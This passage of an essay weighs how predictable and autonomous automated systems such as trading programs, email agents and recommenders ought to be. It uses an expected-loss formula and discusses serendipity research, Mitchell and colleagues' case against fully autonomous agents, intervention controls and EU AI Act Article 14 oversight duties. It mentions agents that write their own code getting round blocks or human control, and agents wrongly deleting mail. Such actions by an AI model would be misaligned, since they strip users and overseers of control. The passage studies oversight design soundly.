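expected loss = chance of a wrong action × (harm per minute × minutes until stopped + harm that cannot be undone)

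Suppose a trading program has a 1 per cent chance of malfunctioning each day, and a malfunction loses $10 million a minute, about the rate at which Knight Capital lost money. If staff take 45 minutes to stop it, the expected loss is 0.01 × $450 million, or $4.5 million a day. If they stop it after one minute, the expected loss is $0.1 million a day. If staff still took 45 minutes, the designer would have to cut the chance of a malfunction to about 0.02 per cent to reduce the expected loss as much.

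The last term in the formula covers harm that is immediate and irreversible, however quickly someone reacts. Suppose each malfunction also reveals a client's plans to the market, which does $50 million of harm. The expected loss is then $5 million with the slow stop and $0.6 million with the fast one. Most of that $0.6 million comes from the leak, so the designer should now work on preventing malfunctions instead of stopping them sooner.

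Unpredictability mainly affects how long users take to notice a mistake. Suppose a simple rule misfiles 2 per cent of a user's email, and she takes a day to find each mistake because she knows the rule. A more accurate model misfiles only 1 per cent, but she can't guess which emails it got wrong and takes three days to find them. If each misfiled email does the same harm every day until she finds it, the model does 50 per cent more harm despite making half as many mistakes. Accuracy mattered more than predictability in the adaptive toolbar experiment, but mistakes there did almost no harm.

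The designer also has to make the same estimate for the alternative. An expected loss of $0.1 million a day is no reason to reject a trading program if the people it replaces would lose more.

### What the formula leaves out

When a single loss could bankrupt a firm, the firm needs a limit on its largest possible loss as well as a low average loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing $450 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $4.5 million, but a firm with $300 million of capital would survive only the smaller loss.

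Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. If the trading program has run for 1,000 days without a malfunction, the true malfunction rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent a day. At that rate, if stopping the program took 45 minutes, the expected loss would be $1.35 million a day.

No one can put a sensible figure on the harm from the worst outcomes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) recounts how computers falsely reported in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. A system that could start a war needs an independent human check, no matter how small the estimated chance of a mistake.

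Harm doesn't always grow steadily. Archiving a landlord's letter does no harm until the deadline in it passes, and then does a lot at once. In a falling market, each sale can make the next one more damaging. Faults can also affect many people at once. If a developer's update causes a million email assistants to make the same wrong inference on the same day, the people who could repair the damage will all be busy at the same time.

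The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. A fund manager may accept the risk of selling too fast, but other investors whose shares fall with hers have not agreed to that risk. If she counts only her own losses, she will take too much risk. Counting everyone's losses isn't enough either, because a small convenience for a million users could then outweigh the loss of one person's only wedding photographs. That person accepted the risk only if she knew that the assistant could permanently delete pictures and had a real choice about it.

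### Unpredictable steps within fixed limits

A user can often accept unpredictable steps if she knows their limits, as the sellers who used Maes's Kasbah agent did. A fixed limit caps the harm in the formula. If a trading program has a 1 per cent chance of malfunctioning and a reliable control stops it after a loss of $2 million, the expected loss is at most $20,000, whatever strategy the program follows. In practice, losses can exceed the limit if prices jump before the program stops.

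An agent that also infers its own limits, such as which files count as unused, is much riskier. The user can't estimate the worst case in advance, because it depends on the same inference that may be wrong.

Actions that each stay within their limits can also cause harm together. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent may do harm by combining operations that each seem safe. For example, an assistant might give a delivery company its user's address and tell a public event page that she will be abroad for two weeks. Anyone who sees both knows when her house will be empty. A designer therefore needs some limits on totals and combinations, such as how much an agent may spend in a day or which private facts it may disclose to anyone.

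### When people value surprise

People sometimes want a system to surprise them. Researchers who study recommenders call a welcome surprise serendipity. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) defines it as a fortuitous encounter with something both refreshing and enriching, a definition developed from the interviews in *What Is Serendipity?* (2025). In one of its examples, someone opens Reddit to read the news, comes across a video about foraging, and discovers a new interest.

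Chance itself can add to the pleasure. Kim, Affonso and colleagues (2021), in *Serendipity*, found that people were more satisfied with a product, and willing to pay more for it, when they came across it unexpectedly and partly by luck. The effect was weaker when the encounter was negative, and it disappeared among people who knew what they were looking for. Therapy Toronto's *Study examines role of serendipity in consumer satisfaction* describes an experiment with music meant to help people concentrate. About half the participants first learned what makes a song good for concentration, and finding a song by chance did not make them enjoy it more.

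In recommenders, surprise seems to help only when the item also suits the user. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) analysed responses from 2,348 users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Each user rated one product, selected by one of four randomly assigned methods. Users were most satisfied with the method designed for serendipity. They were least satisfied with the method that recommended the most-clicked product to everyone, although they found its recommendations the most unexpected.

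This is weaker evidence for surprise than it first appears. People also found the serendipity method's products the most relevant and the best timed, but no more unexpected than those from a method designed for relevance alone. Its success may therefore have had little to do with surprise. Chen and colleagues also found that people who felt more serendipity were more satisfied. But they measured serendipity by asking whether the product was "a pleasant surprise", and anyone who says yes is likely to be satisfied with it.

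Other results are mixed. Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues studied a film recommender in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*. According to Chen and colleagues, the survey covered 475 users and eight definitions of serendipity. Most kinds of serendipity broadened people's tastes, but none made them more satisfied. Binst and Smets point out that researchers have asked very different questions under the name of serendipity, which may explain some of the disagreement.

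A live test on the Chinese shopping app Dewu suggests that a system can offer more novelty without driving people away. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a system that used a month of each person's searches to infer up to 16 further interests, then added matching products to the usual candidates. In a test on 10 per cent of users, two measures of novelty rose by more than 4 per cent, and measures of engagement rose by 0.3 per cent or less.

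More novelty eventually stops helping. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for this point in records of film ratings and music listening. They checked how often a varied set of recommendations included the item the person chose next. On the music data, one common method did steadily worse as variety increased, and people with short histories reached the limit sooner. However, old records can't show how someone would have reacted to a song they were never offered, so this measure probably undervalues surprises.

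All these studies concern products, films, posts or songs that a person could ignore. They provide no evidence that anyone enjoys being surprised by which emails an assistant has deleted.

### Applying the questions to four systems

| | Playlist | Email agent | Trading program | Stall protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong action | A song the listener dislikes | A lost message, or one sent to the wrong person | Possibly millions of dollars | Possibly a crash |
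| Can the user reverse it? | She can skip the song | Yes for archiving, usually not for sending or permanent deletion | Rarely, since completed trades usually stand | Only with enough height |
| Time to notice and stop it | Seconds | Possibly weeks | Too long without automatic limits | Often too long |
| Who bears the harm | The listener | The user and the people she writes to | The firm, its clients and other investors | Passengers and crew |
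| What unpredictability adds | New music | Better sorting | Better prices | Possibly limits that fit the conditions |

A playlist can acceptably be very unpredictable because mistakes waste little time. If one song in four is wrong and the listener skips it after ten seconds, she loses an average of 2.5 seconds per song. But the right amount of novelty varies. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites evidence that people prefer familiar music and play it more often, but also that new recommendations make a service more useful and satisfying. A listener should be able to ask for familiar songs while she works, or rule out explicit lyrics when children are in the car.

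An email agent can use an opaque model to sort and archive messages, because the user can search for them and move them back. It should not have the same freedom to send messages or delete them permanently. The ability to undo an action justifies acting on weaker evidence only if the user notices the mistakes. A short weekly list of archived messages from real people would help the user catch mistakes before they cause harm. Mistakes can also harm the people who write to the user, for instance if the agent archives a job application, and those people never agreed to let it read their mail.

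A fund can reasonably make its trading program hard to predict, because traders who could foresee its next sale could sell first and push the price down. The fund manager doesn't need to predict each order, but she needs to know the lowest price the program will accept, the most it can sell and what will make it stop. Other investors can't set these limits, which is a good reason for regulators to require them.

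Pilots need to know when stall protection will act and what the aircraft will do if they pull the controls fully back, but they don't need to predict how the computers will move each control surface. If the limit adjusts to the conditions, as in the simulator tests at Delft, pilots also need to see or feel it change. Passengers can't judge the risk, so the manufacturer and regulator have to judge it for them.

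### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues think that one kind of system is too risky to build at all. They divide AI agents into five levels according to how much the model controls:

- The model produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next.
- The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
- The model chooses which tool to use and what information to give it.
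- The model also decides which steps to take and when to stop.
- The model writes and runs new code.

They call agents at the last level fully autonomous if the agents can write their own code beyond limits set in advance, and argue that nobody should develop such agents. At the other levels, developers control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get round such a block, or round human control, in a way nobody foresaw.

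The researchers reached this conclusion by examining how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. Some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, also increase, but the researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They favour agents that leave people some control and a reliable means of override.

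Their method can't show how large the risks are, because they drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The definition is also hard to apply to coding agents, which now write and run new code all day. If such an agent can change only one project folder and has no network access, its developers have still set limits in advance. The practical question is then whether those limits hold when the agent tries something unexpected, which developers can test.

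Mitchell and colleagues also summarise the opposing case for full autonomy. Some supporters say it would help scientists understand human intelligence, or that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help end hunger, limit climate change and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system if anyone builds it.

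Even without these hopes, there is a more modest argument for unpredictable systems: if a system makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people who would supervise it, requiring it to behave in ways they can foresee may do more harm than good. The test of Claude Code's permission prompts supports this, since the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

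Better results can justify less predictable actions if someone has measured them in realistic conditions and the possible harm is limited. But better results are a poor argument for removing a system's stop control, because people most need it in situations that nobody thought to test. A stop control that people rarely use also has little effect on the system's performance, provided they can't easily trigger it by accident.

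How much autonomy people want a robot to have seems to depend on the risk of the task. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. The first was fully autonomous, the second learned from the user's demonstrations, a professional operated the third remotely, and the user steered the fourth. For watering plants and fetching the post, people preferred the two robots that acted by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they strongly preferred to steer the robot, and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

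Teaching the robot preserved some of the feeling of control. On a five-point scale, the researchers' model predicted 3.4 for a robot the user steered, 2.5 for one the user taught and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one. Users may therefore be more willing to accept a system that acts by itself if they have set its rules. But the participants were 21 young adults, 18 of them women, who read descriptions of robots rather than using them. Their answers also don't establish whether they would have predicted a real robot's behaviour correctly.

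### Intervening without shutting the system down

When a system does the wrong thing, its user often has to choose between switching it off and putting up with it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes a third option, in which the user makes a temporary change and the system later returns to normal. For example, a truck's automatic brakes may come on unnecessarily when cars join a motorway just in front of it. Some drivers switch the brake assistant off there and forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would avoid this.

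Herrmann sorts such interventions into six levels, from the least mental effort to the most.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a decision for now | Stopping automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Driving by hand past a construction site |
| 3 | Changes data, rules or thresholds for the current situation | Making a self-driving car go slower through beautiful scenery |
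| 4 | Changes settings to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold to find out whether the warning was necessary |
| 5 | Changes future behaviour for a limited time | Reducing garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several processes that affect one another | Delaying a smart home's power-hungry appliances until the sun returns |

Herrmann derived these levels from a theory of how people plan and carry out actions, and has not tested them in experiments. He also knows of no product with a complete interface of this kind. The order still makes sense, because a user can pause a system without understanding it, but to change a threshold she has to predict how it will respond. The less predictable the system is, the more she needs simple controls that work whatever the cause of the problem.

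If users keep making the same intervention, Herrmann recommends changing the system permanently. A driver who suspends the brake assistant at every motorway entrance shouldn't have to do so for years. The system could suggest a change based on her past interventions, but Herrmann wants people to make the final decision.

Automatic resumption suits a brake assistant because leaving the assistant off is dangerous. But if a user stops an email agent because it is deleting the wrong messages, the agent should stay stopped until she restarts it, preferably after she has seen and corrected what it inferred. If it resumed automatically, it would still be acting on the faulty inference, and she might no longer be watching.

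### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires human oversight of a high-risk AI system to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

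Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer missed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss one in 100. But two people looking at the same blurred image often make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

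These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists later deadlines for some public systems, with the last at the end of 2030.

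A playlist or an ordinary email assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 leaves most decisions about them to their developers. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 sets no maximum expected loss and no time within which a person must be able to stop the system. A provider could support its claim that oversight is adequate by measuring how long trained users take to notice and stop a realistic fault, and how much harm the system would do in that time.
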